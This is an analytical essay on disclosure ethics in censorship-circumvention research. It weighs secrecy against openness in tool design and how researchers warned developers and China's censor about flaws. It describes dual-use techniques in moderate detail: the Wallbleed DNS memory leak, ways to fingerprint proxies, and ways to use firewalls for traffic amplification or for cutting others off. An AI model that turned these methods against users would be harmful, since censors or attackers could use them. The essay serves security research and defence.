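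UltraReach responded that Appelbaum had described old versions, and that publishing such details would give oppressive governments a "roadmap" unless the flaws were already fixed or superficial. Some of the flaws had been fixed. Collin Anderson, who had tried to mediate, wrote that UltraReach quietly released a version with the latest changes in the week the report came out. Appelbaum was not a neutral critic, since he acknowledged that the two projects' funding almost certainly overlapped.

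But UltraReach could not assume that governments lacked such a roadmap. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University paper on UltraSurf, a copy of which was in the leaked Geedge files, dates from 2008, three years before Appelbaum began. According to Lantern, the researchers examined the program's instructions as it ran and worked out its proxy protocol, encryption and network layout. Secrecy had therefore not stopped capable researchers in China from studying the tool, and Appelbaum's findings suggest that flaws survived because it lacked friendly reviewers.

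UltraSurf still helped many people, and Dingledine credited its developers with releasing updates quickly when a version stopped working. Secrecy can add to the censor's work each time the developers change something, but it gives less protection to parts that stay the same for years, such as the core encryption.

Haystack failed much faster. Austin Heap, an American programmer, promoted it as a way for Iranians to evade censorship after the disputed 2009 election. The US government licensed its export and the press praised it, although outside experts had not reviewed the code. In September 2010, Appelbaum and other security researchers obtained a copy and concluded that it could expose its users to the Iranian authorities. The project halted testing within days. The researchers needed only a copy of the program to find the danger, and the Iranian government could have obtained one too.

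### When secrecy helps

Secrecy works better for a tool that hardly anyone uses, since censors tend to ignore unpopular tools. Dingledine and Mathewson expected that the censor would never notice most private proxies if volunteers each ran one for a few friends and nobody kept a central list. A small group can also run its own variant of a public protocol.

Such arrangements are hard to expand. Dingledine and Mathewson asked how someone in China would find a person in Ohio willing to run a proxy for them. A tool with few users can also expose them. Dingledine imagined a tool made just for a group of Iranian bloggers. Anyone who discovered that a person had it could guess why. Tor's users include companies, police officers and soldiers, so having it installed reveals much less.

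Developers can publish a tool's design and code without advertising the tool, which keeps some of the benefit of obscurity. Dingledine's impression from experience was that censors tend to leave even popular tools alone if nobody talks about them much, though he admitted that it is hard to stay quiet as a tool grows.

For *Bridging Barriers*, Xue, Ablove and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people from 12 providers of these tools about such choices. The providers, including Psiphon, Outline and Proton VPN, together served more than 100 million users a month. The researchers also questioned 24 users from Russia and China.

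For some providers, the most important secret is who they are. One said that distributors in China and similar places had faced felony charges. Staff at another were so afraid of exposure that they turned down users in China who offered their own computers for testing. This made the tool harder to repair, but a mistake could have led to someone's arrest.

One provider deliberately shows users the same timeout whether the server has revoked their access key or the network has a problem, because a more helpful message might reveal the proxy to a censor's probe. This secrecy is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle because the secret is small and has a specific purpose. The provider admitted that it makes faults harder to diagnose.

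Other providers choose openness to win trust. One publishes its code, commissions a yearly audit to confirm that it keeps no logs, and says where it is based. The head of another service grew up in China and has friends there, but uses their real name so that people can check their background and see that the service is not a police trap. This person had asked other providers why they demanded users' identity documents, and learned that some kept the documents to bargain with if the authorities came after the provider. Users of a closed service are unlikely to discover this.

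Openness doesn't necessarily attract users, however. Many users told Xue and colleagues that they would use whatever tool connected, whether or not they trusted it. One provider also questioned how much security some developers' open-source claims offered. Published code protects people only if someone competent reads it and the operator runs the same code on the servers. The interviews may understate the case for secrecy, because the researchers recruited most providers through existing contacts, and the most frightened developers were probably the least likely to take part.

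### Addresses that expire

Bridge addresses have become harder to keep secret since 2006. Dingledine and Mathewson described an attack in which a censor learns a few bridges, watches who connects to them, sees which other bridges those people use, and repeats. Researchers now call this a zig-zag attack, and the leaked Geedge code shows that the company's main product supports it. In simulations that Lantern summarises, a censor with a good detector found almost all of a fixed set of proxies before step 300. When the proxies were short-lived, like Snowflake's, more than 95% of users could still connect after 360 steps.

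Short-lived addresses need to stay hidden only until the tool replaces them. Suppose a censor blocks a working address after an average time of 1/*d*, and the tool replaces a blocked address after an average time of 1/*r*. Each address is then blocked for a fraction *d*/(*d* + *r*) of the time. A user with *n* addresses that fail independently has no working address for (*d*/(*d* + *r*))^*n* of the time. If the tool replaces addresses as fast as the censor finds them, seven addresses reduce this to 0.8%. If the censor is twice as fast, the user needs twelve for the same result. But a zig-zag attack makes the failures dependent, since a censor that watches one user may find all of that user's addresses together.

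Tools now use several kinds of secrets that are short-lived or shared with few people. The Tor Project's Lox system gives each new bridge to only ten users at first. CensorLess, a 2026 design, runs proxies as small programs on Amazon's cloud and keeps replacing them. Its designers expect a censor to take about two days to find and block one.

Developers can also change a tool's settings quickly. During Iran's shutdown in June 2025, BeePass, which had more than 500,000 daily users when the shutdown began, tested different ports and opening bytes on live connections to find which ones the filter let through. Psiphon, which can switch between several protocols, kept 1.5 million people connected at once, about a third of its usual number in Iran. Both results favour tools that can change quickly, and developers can build such tools with public code.

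Public designs with changing addresses still fail in some places. A report from Fuzhou in August 2026, also summarised by Lantern, found that Tor's bridges, Snowflake and most other services no longer worked there. The report covers only one city, and the few services that still partly worked used V2Ray, whose code is also public. It is therefore evidence of strong local censorship, but gives no reason to prefer closed tools.

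For a tool meant for the general public, the cases support this division:

| Part of the tool | Public or secret | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and source code, including the server's | Public | The censor can study a copy of the program anyway, and outside reviewers can find dangerous mistakes |
| Attacks the tool should and should not resist | Public | Reviewers can test the claims, and users can judge their risk |
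| Rules for distributing addresses | Public | They can still work if repeated requests are expensive and the authority's key stays hidden |
| What the operator records about users | Public | Users can't see this for themselves |
| Working addresses and the authority's key | Secret | The censor could use them to block or map the network |
| Addresses and distribution methods in reserve | Secret | They are useful only if the censor has not prepared for them |
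| The reason a server refused a connection | Secret | It could confirm to a probe that the server is a proxy |
| Names of developers and distributors whom the censor can arrest | Secret | A new release can't undo an arrest |

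## Telling tool developers before the public

Most circumvention tools have public code, so an engineer who works for the censor and reads about a weakness can check the same day whether a tool still has it. Researchers therefore try to tell developers first and give them time to act. With ordinary software, the researcher writes to the company that makes the program, the company repairs it, and most copies update themselves. A researcher who finds a weakness in circumvention tools has to do more of the work:

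1. Find every tool that has the weakness, including tools outside the study.
2. Send the developers a working repair along with the finding.
3. Agree with them on a publication date.
4. Check before that date that the repair has reached users.

### Why this is harder than with ordinary software

Finding every affected tool is difficult because developers copy code from each other. OpenVPN, the most common protocol among commercial VPN services, is easy to recognise, so companies disguise it. *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (Xue, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) found that four of the five top-ranked providers used something almost identical to an unofficial patch that scrambles packets with a simple operation called XOR. OpenVPN's developers had rejected the patch and preferred to leave disguises to other projects. A researcher who finds a flaw in the patch therefore can't get it fixed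 by writing to OpenVPN, and has to find each company that copied the patch.

Many maintainers are also anonymous. Wu and colleagues credit developers known only as zonyitoo, nekohasekai and database64128, and leave two service providers unnamed. Anonymity doesn't stop maintainers from fixing their code, but it makes it hard for a researcher to tell whether the recipient, or a friend who sees the message, works for the censor.

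A working fix matters because developers are short of time and may not get to a problem for months if they receive only a description of it.

An agreed disclosure date protects an open-source tool less than it protects a company's product, because once a repair appears in a public repository, the censor can find the weakness by comparing the new code with the old. If several tools share the weakness, the first to release a repair exposes the others, so the developers should also agree on when to release their repairs.

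Users may then be unable to install the repair. According to Chinese how-to guides that Lantern summarises, forged DNS answers were keeping people in mainland China from reaching GitHub in February 2026. If so, the site has become less dependable since Fifield wrote in 2017 that China had never blocked it for more than a few days. The guides suggest using copies of GitHub on other sites, but warn that whoever runs them might steal passwords. During Iran's June 2025 shutdown, the authorities blocked text messages carrying sign-up codes from abroad, so people could not activate a new VPN. In April 2026, some Chinese resellers under pressure from the authorities switched to private protocols that work only with their own apps, so a repair to the standard apps no longer reaches their customers.

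### Shadowsocks and its relatives, 2021–2023

When the Great Firewall began blocking fully encrypted traffic in November 2021, the researchers told the public first, publishing details on November 16, ten days after users had reported the blocking. This was sensible because the censor knew it had changed its system, users could see that their servers had failed, and developers needed to know why.

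The researchers then looked for a workaround. Fifty-eight days after the public notice, on January 13, 2022, they shared one privately with a group of developers. By the next day, the developers of Shadowsocks-rust, V2Ray and Sagernet had added it to their clients as an option.

Tool developers could move this fast because the workaround needed no change to any server. A Shadowsocks connection opens with 16 or 32 random bytes that the client chooses, and the server accepts whatever it receives. The firewall let through connections that began with six printable characters, so the client only had to choose opening bytes that did. That leaves 26 random bytes in a 32-byte opening, more than a 16-byte opening has in total, so the change doesn't endanger the encryption. It also helped that V2Ray's developer, Xiaokang Wang, was a co-author of the study.

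Other tools took much longer. Shadowsocks-go got a customisable version of the workaround on October 4, 2022, and Outline's client got one on October 25, more than nine months after the private notice. GFW Report's modified Shadowsocks came out the same month with a more robust workaround. It pads each packet to escape the firewall's bit count, then shuffles the bits so that the padding doesn't stand out. This would still work if the censor began looking past the opening bytes. But the server has to reverse the shuffling, so the user must update both the client and the server.

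The largest reported benefit was in Iran, which the researchers had not studied. One provider turned on Outline's workaround in November 2022 and reported the following February that its service there had gone from completely blocked to 850,000 daily users. Lantern's developers reported that the protocol they had adopted accounted for most of their Iranian traffic from January 2023. These are the providers' own figures, without a comparison group, and some of the 850,000 may have switched from other tools. But extra demand alone can't bring users to a blocked service, so the workaround very probably made the growth possible.

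That provider turned the workaround on about ten months after the first developers received it. During that time, the delay harmed its users more than a leak could have, because they didn't yet have the workaround to lose. Researchers who share a workaround should therefore check back with developers after a month or two and offer help to any who haven't adopted it.

### QUIC tools in 2025

For their QUIC study, Zohaib and colleagues contacted the developers of Firefox, the QUIC libraries Neqo and quic-go, and six circumvention tools: Lantern, Hysteria, TUIC, sing-box, V2Ray and Xray.

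The researchers offered several workarounds. The firewall inspects only the first packet of a connection, so a client can send a meaningless packet ahead of the real one. The server ignores the meaningless packet, and the firewall doesn't inspect the packets that follow. The developers of quic-go instead split the site's name into pieces, and made this the default in the version they released on May 23, 2025.

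Tools built on quic-go then only had to adopt the new version. V2Ray did so on May 26, Xray on June 6 and Hysteria on June 7. The sing-box release is dated May 22, a day before quic-go's, perhaps because the sing-box developers used an early copy of the library. It was a test version that many users would not have installed.

The fix spread faster than it had with Shadowsocks, mainly because these tools share a library. Shadowsocks exists in many independent versions, and somebody had to change each one. A researcher should therefore look for a shared component before contacting the developers of individual tools, though its maintainers have to be willing to help, and OpenVPN's were not. It is less certain how long the whole process took, because Zohaib and colleagues don't say when they contacted each project. Blocking had begun in April 2024, so users of these tools had already waited more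 than thirteen months for the library to be fixed.

Firefox should not count as a success for disclosure, because it made the same change before the researchers contacted Mozilla, which makes the browser. Neqo, the library Firefox uses, added the name-splitting on January 27, 2025, and Firefox turned it on by default on April 30, also before the contact. Neqo's developers wanted to vary the form of their packets so that network equipment would not come to depend on one pattern, a practice called greasing. Chrome had been scattering the opening message since 2021 for separate reasons, and from September 2024 the message was often too large for a single packet.

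The browsers' changes helped the tools anyway. If only circumvention tools split up the name, the censor could recognise them by the splits. Because Firefox and Chrome do something similar, a censor that blocked all such connections would also block QUIC traffic from ordinary browsers. Persuading a popular browser to adopt a workaround may therefore protect a tool's users better than keeping the workaround secret.

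### Silent servers

In the Shadowsocks and QUIC cases, developers exploited a gap in the firewall. A paper that shows how to detect a tool is more dangerous to publish, because the censor can use the method and the developers have to remove whatever makes the tool detectable.

*Detecting Probe-resistant Proxies* (Frolov, Wampler and Wustrow, 2020) is the best example of careful disclosure. It examines obfs4 and four other protocols whose servers resist active probing by staying silent to anyone who doesn't know a secret. But very few ordinary servers are silent. When the researchers sent a range of probes to 433,286 servers seen in the University of Colorado's traffic, 94% replied with data to at least one probe, and about 26,000 did not.

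To pick out the proxies, the researchers looked at how servers close connections. A typical server waits for a fixed number of bytes, checks them, and closes the connection if they are invalid. A Shadowsocks server, for example, keeps waiting after 49 random bytes but closes the connection at 50. Only 30 of the 433,286 servers closed at that point. By combining such thresholds with how long a server waits before timing out, the researchers could identify four of the five protocols with a false alarm rate below 0.001%. The test labelled eight servers in the university's traffic as Psiphon's, and Psiphon confirmed seven of them.

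The exception was MTProto, the protocol of the messaging app Telegram, whose servers never close a failed connection. Thousands of ordinary servers behave the same way, so the test couldn't tell them apart from MTProto servers. The researchers could therefore recommend that the other tools also keep failed connections open indefinitely, with MTProto as evidence that this worked.

Four developers released repairs before the researchers presented the paper on February 23–26, 2020:

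| Tool or protocol | Bytes before the server closed | Repair released | Days before the conference opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psiphon's Obfuscated SSH | 24 | May 13, 2019 | 286 |
| Tor's obfs4 | 8,192 to 16,384, varying by server | June 21, 2019 | 247 |
| Outline's Shadowsocks | 50 | September 4, 2019 | 172 |
| Lantern's Lampshade | 256 | October 31, 2019 | 115 |

Each of these developers had nearly four months or more to get the new version onto servers. But the repairs came out over five and a half months, so a censor that studied Psiphon's change in May could have looked for the same behavior in Lampshade until the end of October. Three of the repairs were also incomplete. Psiphon followed the advice to wait forever, but the other tools still closed the connection once the client had stopped sending for a while, and Frolov and colleagues warned that a censor might detect that timing.

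People who ran their own servers were harder to help, because each of them would have to hear about the problem and install a new version. The researchers also tested a Python version of Shadowsocks, which does not appear in their list of repairs. From eight suspected servers in a random scan, they extrapolated that it was running on about a million combinations of address and port worldwide, but on perhaps 2,285 machines, because some machines had hundreds of ports open. Both estimates are very rough.

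Two of the researchers, Frolov and Wustrow, also worked on a lasting solution. Later in 2020 they proposed HTTPT, a proxy that uses the web's ordinary encrypted protocol and doesn't rely on staying unusually silent when probed, according to *Paper summary*, a post about the design on a circumvention forum.

### OpenVPN

Two years after Frolov and colleagues tested five protocols, Xue and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in OpenVPN, which the earlier study had not covered. Their probe sends a complete message and the same message one byte short. An OpenVPN server that requires a secret closes the connection immediately after the complete message but waits for the missing byte of the other. Researchers should therefore check tools outside their study for similar weaknesses, since a published method can expose a tool whose developers never received a warning.

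Before probing, Xue and colleagues picked out suspicious connections by watching traffic. The first byte of each OpenVPN packet gives its type and has about ten possible values. The XOR patch changes this byte but always turns the same type into the same new value, so a filter can ignore what the values are and count how many different ones appear. It flags a connection if the opening packets contain between four and ten different values and the two that started the session don't return once the two sides have agreed on their keys. The researchers also looked for OpenVPN's acknowledgement packets, which are all the same size and cluster near the start. These can still be detected inside an encrypted tunnel unless the tunnel adds random padding.

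The researchers tested the method at Merit, a regional internet provider serving about a million people. Of the OpenVPN connections they made themselves, it identified 1,718 of 2,000 ordinary ones and 1,468 of 2,020 disguised ones. It worked against 34 of 41 disguised configurations, including some from companies that advertised their service as undetectable.

Among about ten million other connections long enough to judge, the method flagged 3,638. The researchers found evidence that 3,245 of these were OpenVPN, which puts the false alarm rate at no more than 0.0039%. But 2,580 of the flagged connections came from one pair of machines, apparently a smart locker at a university contacting its manufacturer. These don't count as false alarms, because the locker did use OpenVPN. A censor that blocked everything the method flagged would still have cut off the locker, so the false alarm rate understates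 the collateral damage.

The disclosure was less complete than in 2020. The researchers ran their test in August 2021, and when the paper appeared a year later they were still "in the process of responsibly disclosing" the findings to the VPN companies. They argued that users deserved accurate information about services sold as undetectable, particularly in countries where using a VPN is illegal. That is a strong reason to publish, but it doesn't explain why they had not told all the companies first. Only 24 providers in the study offered a disguised service, and a researcher can write to 24 companies in a few days.

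Early notice would have been useful, because companies could make some repairs without users doing anything. For 34 of the 41 disguised configurations, the researchers found an ordinary OpenVPN server in the same block of eight internet addresses. A censor that suspects a disguised server can therefore confirm its suspicion by probing the neighbouring addresses. A company can prevent this by moving its disguised servers away from the ordinary ones, whereas adding random padding requires new software.

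### Weaknesses shared by almost every proxy

More recent papers detect proxies by signals that proxying itself produces. In 2024, Xue and co-authors published one on what they called encapsulated TLS handshakes. When someone opens a secure website through a proxy, the browser and the site still exchange messages to set up their own encrypted session, and these travel inside the encrypted connection to the proxy. The censor can't read them, but it can recognise their typical sizes and directions. As the MESA Lab's reader noted, the method detected far fewer proxies when a tool combined several streams in one connection. This gave developers a partial fix to work on, but MESA knew about it too.

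*The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (2025) uses timing instead. A proxy acknowledges a user's packet as soon as it arrives, but the website's answer comes from further away, whereas on a direct connection both replies come from the same place. A censor can compare the two delays without knowing anything about the tool's protocol. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the method detected more than 70% of proxy traffic for every combination of user and proxy location tested, according to the Circumvention Corpus, a collection of research summaries. Any proxy that forwards packets without changing their timing is vulnerable, and delaying packets to hide the difference makes a tool slower.

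A false alarm rate of 1% is too high for automatic blocking. If one connection in 1,000 goes to a proxy, then among 100,000 connections the method would find 70 of the 100 proxy connections and wrongly flag 999 others. But a censor could use the method to choose which servers to probe, and Frolov and colleagues had pointed out that active probes are well suited to confirming such suspicions. A paper that looks harmless because of its error rate may be dangerous in combination with an older one, so researchers should consider both when they judge the risk of publishing.

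In *Server, Client, or Relay?*, Almutairi, Harfoush and Viniotis (2026) propose a still simpler signal. A web server mostly receives connections and a home computer mostly makes them, but a proxy does both, since it receives connections from its users and then connects to the sites they want. If one of those sites is in the user's country, the censor sees the user connect to a foreign address and the same address connect back into the country.

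They tested this on 17 terabytes of traffic that a Japanese research network recorded on a single day in April 2025, treating Japan as the censoring country. The test flagged 96 of 414 known proxies, or 23%. It also flagged 214 of 97,651 other servers. A commercial database listed 35 of those as proxies or VPNs, which leaves 179 false alarms, a rate of 0.18%. But 58% of the 310 flagged servers were not known to be proxies, so a censor that blocked them all would mostly block ordinary servers.

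The authors expect better results from their full design, which would examine only networks that rent out servers and give more weight to proxies that visit news or social media sites. Their data didn't let them test either step. The 414 proxies used OpenVPN, WireGuard or SOCKS, so the experiment doesn't directly show how well the method finds Shadowsocks or V2Ray, which the paper names as vulnerable.

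The four-page paper reports no contact with developers and proposes no fix, but its results suggest one. Almutairi and colleagues think that many of the proxies they missed carried only certain traffic and so made no connections to Japanese websites. Users can set many tools to open domestic sites directly and send only foreign traffic through the proxy, which would remove much of the signal. Lantern suggests giving a proxy a separate address for its outgoing connections. This would help less if the two addresses were neighbours, given how Xue and colleagues found disguised VPN servers. Lantern also draws on the paper to suggest hosting proxies outside commercial data centres, as Snowflake does with volunteers' browsers, though most people who rent a single server can't do that.

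### An embargo without a repair

An embargo is most useful when developers are preparing a repair. Suppose they need *R* months to get it to users, the censor needs *L* months to turn a published method into working equipment, and the researchers wait *E* months after telling the developers before they publish. Users are then exposed for *R* − *E* − *L* months, or not at all if that is zero or less. If *R* is 9 and *L* is 3, an embargo of six months is enough, and a longer one gives users no more protection.

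If no repair exists, *R* has no limit. Waiting postpones the exposure but doesn't shorten it, and there is no obvious date to stop waiting. An embargo may also delay the censor by less than its full length, because the censor may find the method independently. If its chance of doing so is the same every month, and it would take 1/*h* months on average, an embargo of *E* months delays the censor by an average of (1 − e^(−*hE*))/*h* months. For example, if the censor would take 24 months on average, a six-month embargo would delay it by an average of 5.3 months and an 18-month embargo by 12.7.

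Those months may be valuable to people who would otherwise lose their only connection. But secrecy also leaves users trusting a tool that a capable censor may already be able to recognise. An early warning would help them little if the censor only blocks the server, because they would notice at once, but it could keep someone out of prison if the censor records who was connected and sends the police. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the method is hard to discover and the censor would use it only for blocking, and weak when the method is obvious and the country punishes users.

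Even if developers can't fully fix a flaw before publication, they can look for settings that weaken the signal, prepare a second protocol that doesn't share the flaw, and privately warn the users at greatest risk. The researchers can help by testing these measures with the same detector, as Frolov and colleagues did when they searched their data for the behaviour that would blend in best. A redesign takes longer. *CenShaper: Shaping Proxy Traffic for Censorship Circumvention* (2026) cites both the 2024 attack on nested sessions and the 2025 attack on timing, and describes a defence that researchers were still working on in November 2026.

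An embargo does none of this if the developers aren't told. In July 2026 the Saudi Digital Library added a record for a doctoral thesis by Almutairi, lead author of the Japanese experiment. *Proxy Detection via Passive Traffic Analysis and Fingerprinting* (Almutairi, 2026) presents three ways for a censor to find proxies by watching traffic, and discusses countermeasures to each. The record includes a request to withhold the thesis from the public for 18 months, to protect the originality of the work until journals and conferences have published it. But the public abstract already says that censors could detect proxies from home routers and from domestic web-tracking systems, while developers who haven't received the thesis can't read its countermeasures until the embargo ends.

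## Deciding whether to tell the censor about a flaw in its own system

Only the censor can repair a flaw in the Great Firewall itself, so researchers have to decide whether reporting it would do more to protect users or to strengthen the blocking. Two teams that published in 2025 faced this choice, and one made opposite decisions about two flaws in the same filter. Both teams regarded CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response body, as the place to send a report.

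### How a false length exposed the firewall's memory

The GFW uses at least three kinds of device to forge answers to name lookups. Until March 2024, one kind had a flaw that let anyone read small pieces of its memory. In *Wallbleed*, Fan, Sippe and colleagues (2025) named the flaw after Heartbleed, a bug that had let strangers read the memory of web servers.

In a name lookup, a number before each part of the site's name gives that part's length. For rsf.org, the site of Reporters Without Borders, the lookup contains a 3, the letters "rsf", another 3, the letters "org" and a zero to mark the end. The flaw worked like this:

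1. The researchers sent a lookup for rsf.org from abroad to an address in China, but changed the second 3 to 32.
2. The device copied the packet into its memory and read the name. It didn't check whether the packet was long enough to hold 32 more characters, so it read past the end into whatever was stored next.
3. To compare the name with its blocklist, the device converted it to plain text, which stopped at the first zero. The result was still "rsf.org", a blocked name, so the device prepared a forged answer.
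4. A forged answer repeats the question. The device copied in the name as it had read it, extra bytes included, and sent everything back to the researchers.

This example returned 29 bytes of memory, which contained part of a message that home devices use to find each other. With a shorter blocked name and a larger false length, the team could get up to 125 bytes. They couldn't choose what they received, but they could repeat the request as often as they liked.

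To find out whether the leaked memory held real traffic, the team sent packets containing a recognisable text across the border and looked for that text in the leaks. They recovered pieces of it 3,521 times, and 99% of the pieces were less than 1.5 seconds old. The devices were therefore leaking traffic that had just passed them, including traffic unrelated to name lookups.

Between November 2021 and November 2023, the team sent 100 of these lookups a second and collected 5.1 billion responses. A program searched the responses for revealing strings and reported only the number of matches. About 2 million responses (roughly one in 2,500) contained the label that precedes a web cookie, which can keep someone logged in to a site. About 26,900 (roughly one in 190,000) contained a password field from a web address. Many of the fragments were probably too short to help a thief, and encrypted traffic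 would have been unreadable.

The flaw affected all of China. In August 2023, lookups sent to 242 million addresses produced leaks, and a sample of those addresses included some in every province. Lookups sent to at least 6,822 addresses outside China also produced leaks, because some traffic between other countries crosses China's network border.

The censor's engineers began repairing the flaw in September 2023, and by November 1 the original lookup no longer leaked memory. But they had overlooked one of the conditions under which the device stopped reading a name, so a slightly different lookup still did. They fixed this on March 28, 2024. In the hour before that fix, 80% of the addresses still leaking belonged to China's education and research network, which apparently maintains part of the firewall on its own schedule. A report to one Chinese body may therefore have to reach several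 groups of engineers before everyone is safe.

### The plan to report it

Fan and colleagues decided to tell CNCERT about the flaw, but only after using it to learn as much as they could about the firewall. The censor finished fixing the flaw before the researchers had sent a report.

They planned to report the flaw because it endangered users' privacy, and the danger would grow once the paper explained the method to people who didn't care about users' safety. They also reasoned that a repair wouldn't improve the censorship, because the devices forged the same answers with or without the flaw. They wrote that their allegiance was "not to bug-fixing in the abstract, but to the security of users", and that they would have had no obligation to report an error that merely let some forbidden connections through.

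They also maintained that the only correct repair was to remove the devices. The government's engineers instead patched Wallbleed twice, which gives no hint that a leak would persuade anyone to dismantle the system. This weakens one argument for reporting nothing, which is that flaws that hurt ordinary people and businesses give the government a reason to remove the firewall, and each repair takes away one of those reasons. Withholding reports would also put pressure on the government by leaving people exposed to a risk they had never agreed to.

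### What the reviewers objected to

The researchers had told a university review board that the leaked memory might include other people's traffic and IP addresses. The board exempted the study on the ground that it did not involve human subjects. Reviewers for the NDSS security conference thought the exemption left ethical questions unanswered and asked the authors to challenge it. The authors agreed that the questions were difficult but didn't think a review board should settle them, or that researchers should have to contest a board's decision. They warned colleagues against using boards "as a stand-in for ethical decisions". The same gap had appeared in the Encore dispute, where two boards declined to review an experiment because of how the rules define a human subject.

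The NDSS programme committee accepted the paper but had reservations about the ethics of the experiments, according to CyberInsider's *Wallbleed flaw in China's Great Firewall exposed private data*. The committee acknowledged the technical contribution without endorsing the method, and advised researchers to seek legal guidance before similar work, particularly on critical government infrastructure. The conference's ethics review board had also examined the study. The Internet Society's *Proceedings of the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium* (2025) has a notice that including any paper doesn't necessarily imply endorsement, but the committee's reservations were specific to this one.

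In CyberInsider's account, the concern was about probing a government's system, not about the plan to tell CNCERT. The researchers had a good answer to the worry about damaging the network. The devices work on copies of the traffic, so a crash would have stopped the forgeries without interrupting anyone's connection. For the first 18 months, the team also sent lookups only to machines they controlled. Privacy was a more serious problem, because the team spent two years collecting fragments of strangers' traffic (they deleted the data on publication). Legal advice might protect researchers in that position, but it wouldn't protect the people whose traffic they collected.

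### Did waiting leave users exposed?

The team began studying the flaw in October 2021, and the censor completed its first patch 25 months later. If the danger to users was a good reason to report the flaw, it was also a good reason to report it early.

Other people could find the flaw, and at least two did. Sakamoto and Wedwards (2024), in *Bleeding Wall*, describe how a similar flaw from 2010 led them to it in September 2023. They collected 13 billion leaks in three days and found more than 3 million pieces of potentially sensitive data, including login tokens and email credentials. Most of the cases they checked by hand were incomplete or gave no clue to which service they belonged. Still, two people with rented servers had collected more in three days than Fan's team had in two years, and a spy agency could have done the same without publishing anything. (Both later became co-authors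 of the Wallbleed paper.)

That rediscovery came about two years after Fan's team had started, which gives a rough idea of how quickly the danger grew. If outsiders find such a flaw at random, once every 24 months on average, the chance that at least one will find it within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/24), which is 12% for a delay of three months and 65% for a delay of 25. A single case is very weak evidence for the rate, and the true rate may be higher, since people who find a flaw in order to exploit it don't announce it.

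An early report would have helped only if the censor had acted on it. The engineers started in September 2023 and took more than six months to close both versions of the flaw. If they had received a report in October 2021 and worked at the same speed, they would have finished in the spring of 2022, almost two years earlier than they did. If CNCERT had ignored the report, users would have been no worse off, because the censor could already read their traffic without the leak.

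The researchers learned more about how the firewall works inside by waiting. They saw that each device ran several separate processes, and they watched the engineers test and install a patch region by region. They also saw four odd bytes at the start of each leak disappear in two stages, in September 2022 and June 2023, which a short study would have missed. But the researchers don't turn any of these findings into a new way for users to get past the firewall in the paper.

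The objection is therefore mostly right. A few months of study before reporting is defensible, but the team finished its first round of tests in February 2022, and waiting another year and a half is hard to justify by the interests of the people whose traffic was leaking. The best defence of the delay is that nobody knew whether CNCERT would respond, but the researchers could have found out by writing to it.

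Measurements may also alert a censor to a flaw before researchers have decided whether to disclose it. Fan's team scanned the whole public internet for the flaw on June 25 and August 23, 2023, and the censor carried out the first stage of its repair between September 6 and 14. Sakamoto and Wedwards were making their own first measurements that month. Nobody outside the censor knows what prompted the repair, and the censor had apparently not noticed nearly two years of steady probing. But a team that wants to control when the censor finds out should choose the timing before it starts large scans.

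### Turning a firewall against other people

Flaws in a firewall can expose its users to attacks as well as to a loss of privacy. In two papers from 2021, Kevin Bock and co-authors showed that outsiders can use censorship devices to attack others. *Weaponizing Middleboxes for TCP Reflected Amplification* describes how attackers can flood a victim with unwanted traffic. An attacker sends a small forbidden request with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the device sends its larger response to the victim. *Your Censor is My Censor* describes an attack that exploits residual censorship, in which a firewall keeps blocking traffic for minutes after a forbidden request. If an attacker forges a forbidden request that seems to come from the victim, the firewall cuts the victim off from the site or server named as the destination.

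Wallbleed made it easier to use the GFW to flood a target with traffic. Earlier research had found the GFW to be a weak amplifier that returned only 1.45 times as much data as it received. Sakamoto and Wedwards calculated that a 46-byte packet could now produce a 186-byte response, about 4 times as large. Some misconfigured routers also pass the same packet back and forth across the firewall, which responds each time. In the worst case the authors found, one packet drew 119 responses, which together contained 481 times as much data as the original packet.

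Zohaib and colleagues found that China's QUIC filter was open to the other kind of attack. When the filter detects a forbidden name, it blocks everything the sender transmits to that port on that server for three minutes. A single packet can trigger this block, and QUIC's underlying protocol, UDP, has no opening exchange to confirm who sent a packet. An attacker who can forge sender addresses can therefore block communication between two computers for three minutes at a time, and can do so repeatedly. The researchers warned that an attacker could cut China off from name servers abroad and cause widespread outages.

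They tested this on their own machines. They rented 32 servers, one in each region outside China where Amazon's cloud operated, and had each one send a request to their machine in Guangzhou every five seconds for half an hour. Meanwhile, one computer in the United States sent forged packets that seemed to come from those servers.

| Servers | Share of requests that reached Guangzhou |
|---|---|
| 17 | 3–7% |
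| 7 | 31–68% |
| 8 | 100% |

The unaffected servers were mostly around the Pacific, probably because the forged packets took a different route and met different filtering devices. An attacker with computers in several places could presumably have reached more of them. But the results don't show that the whole country was equally vulnerable. The researchers had picked the Guangzhou machine because traffic from abroad could still trigger the filter there, which was no longer true of most of their machines in China.

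### Two decisions about one filter

The same team had found that the QUIC filter could be overloaded. They sent up to 1.5 million packets a second past the firewall from the University of Michigan, set to expire before they reached anyone's computer. The more QUIC packets they sent, the more forbidden connections got through. Random packets of the same size had no such effect, so the filter was overloaded by decryption rather than by the volume of traffic. Some malformed packets also used up its capacity, even though the filter would never have blocked them.

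The team told the censor about the attack that cuts connections, because the attack could harm users. They told developers of circumvention tools about the overload before publishing it, but didn't warn the censor privately, because that would have given it time to strengthen the filter before the developers could learn from the weakness.

The decision about the overload depended on what the filter does when it runs out of capacity. If it had dropped all traffic, anyone who overloaded it would have cut off innocent people too. The researchers had good evidence that this wouldn't happen. During the day, when QUIC traffic was heavy, the filter already missed most forbidden connections, while other traffic went through normally. They also checked the network throughout the experiment and saw no loss.

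The team emailed CNCERT on January 22, 2025, according to the paper, though the printed copy of the email is dated the next day. They sent a copy to Fang Binxing, Geedge's chief scientist. The email, written in English and Chinese, linked to a private web page in each language and described only the attack on users. The team recommended shutting down the QUIC filter permanently. As a weaker remedy, they suggested that Chinese networks block outgoing packets with forged sender addresses, but warned that an attacker needs only one network that still lets them out.

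Nobody replied. By February 24, the English page had received 37 visits and the Chinese page none. The researchers took the visits as a sign that their message had arrived. It probably had, but the count doesn't show who opened the page or whether anyone with authority over the filter read it.

On March 13, QUIC packets from outside China stopped triggering the filter, so attackers abroad could no longer use it to cut connections, though an attacker inside China still could. The researchers said they didn't know whether their email had caused the change, and noted that a similar change had followed the public report on ESNI blocking in 2020.

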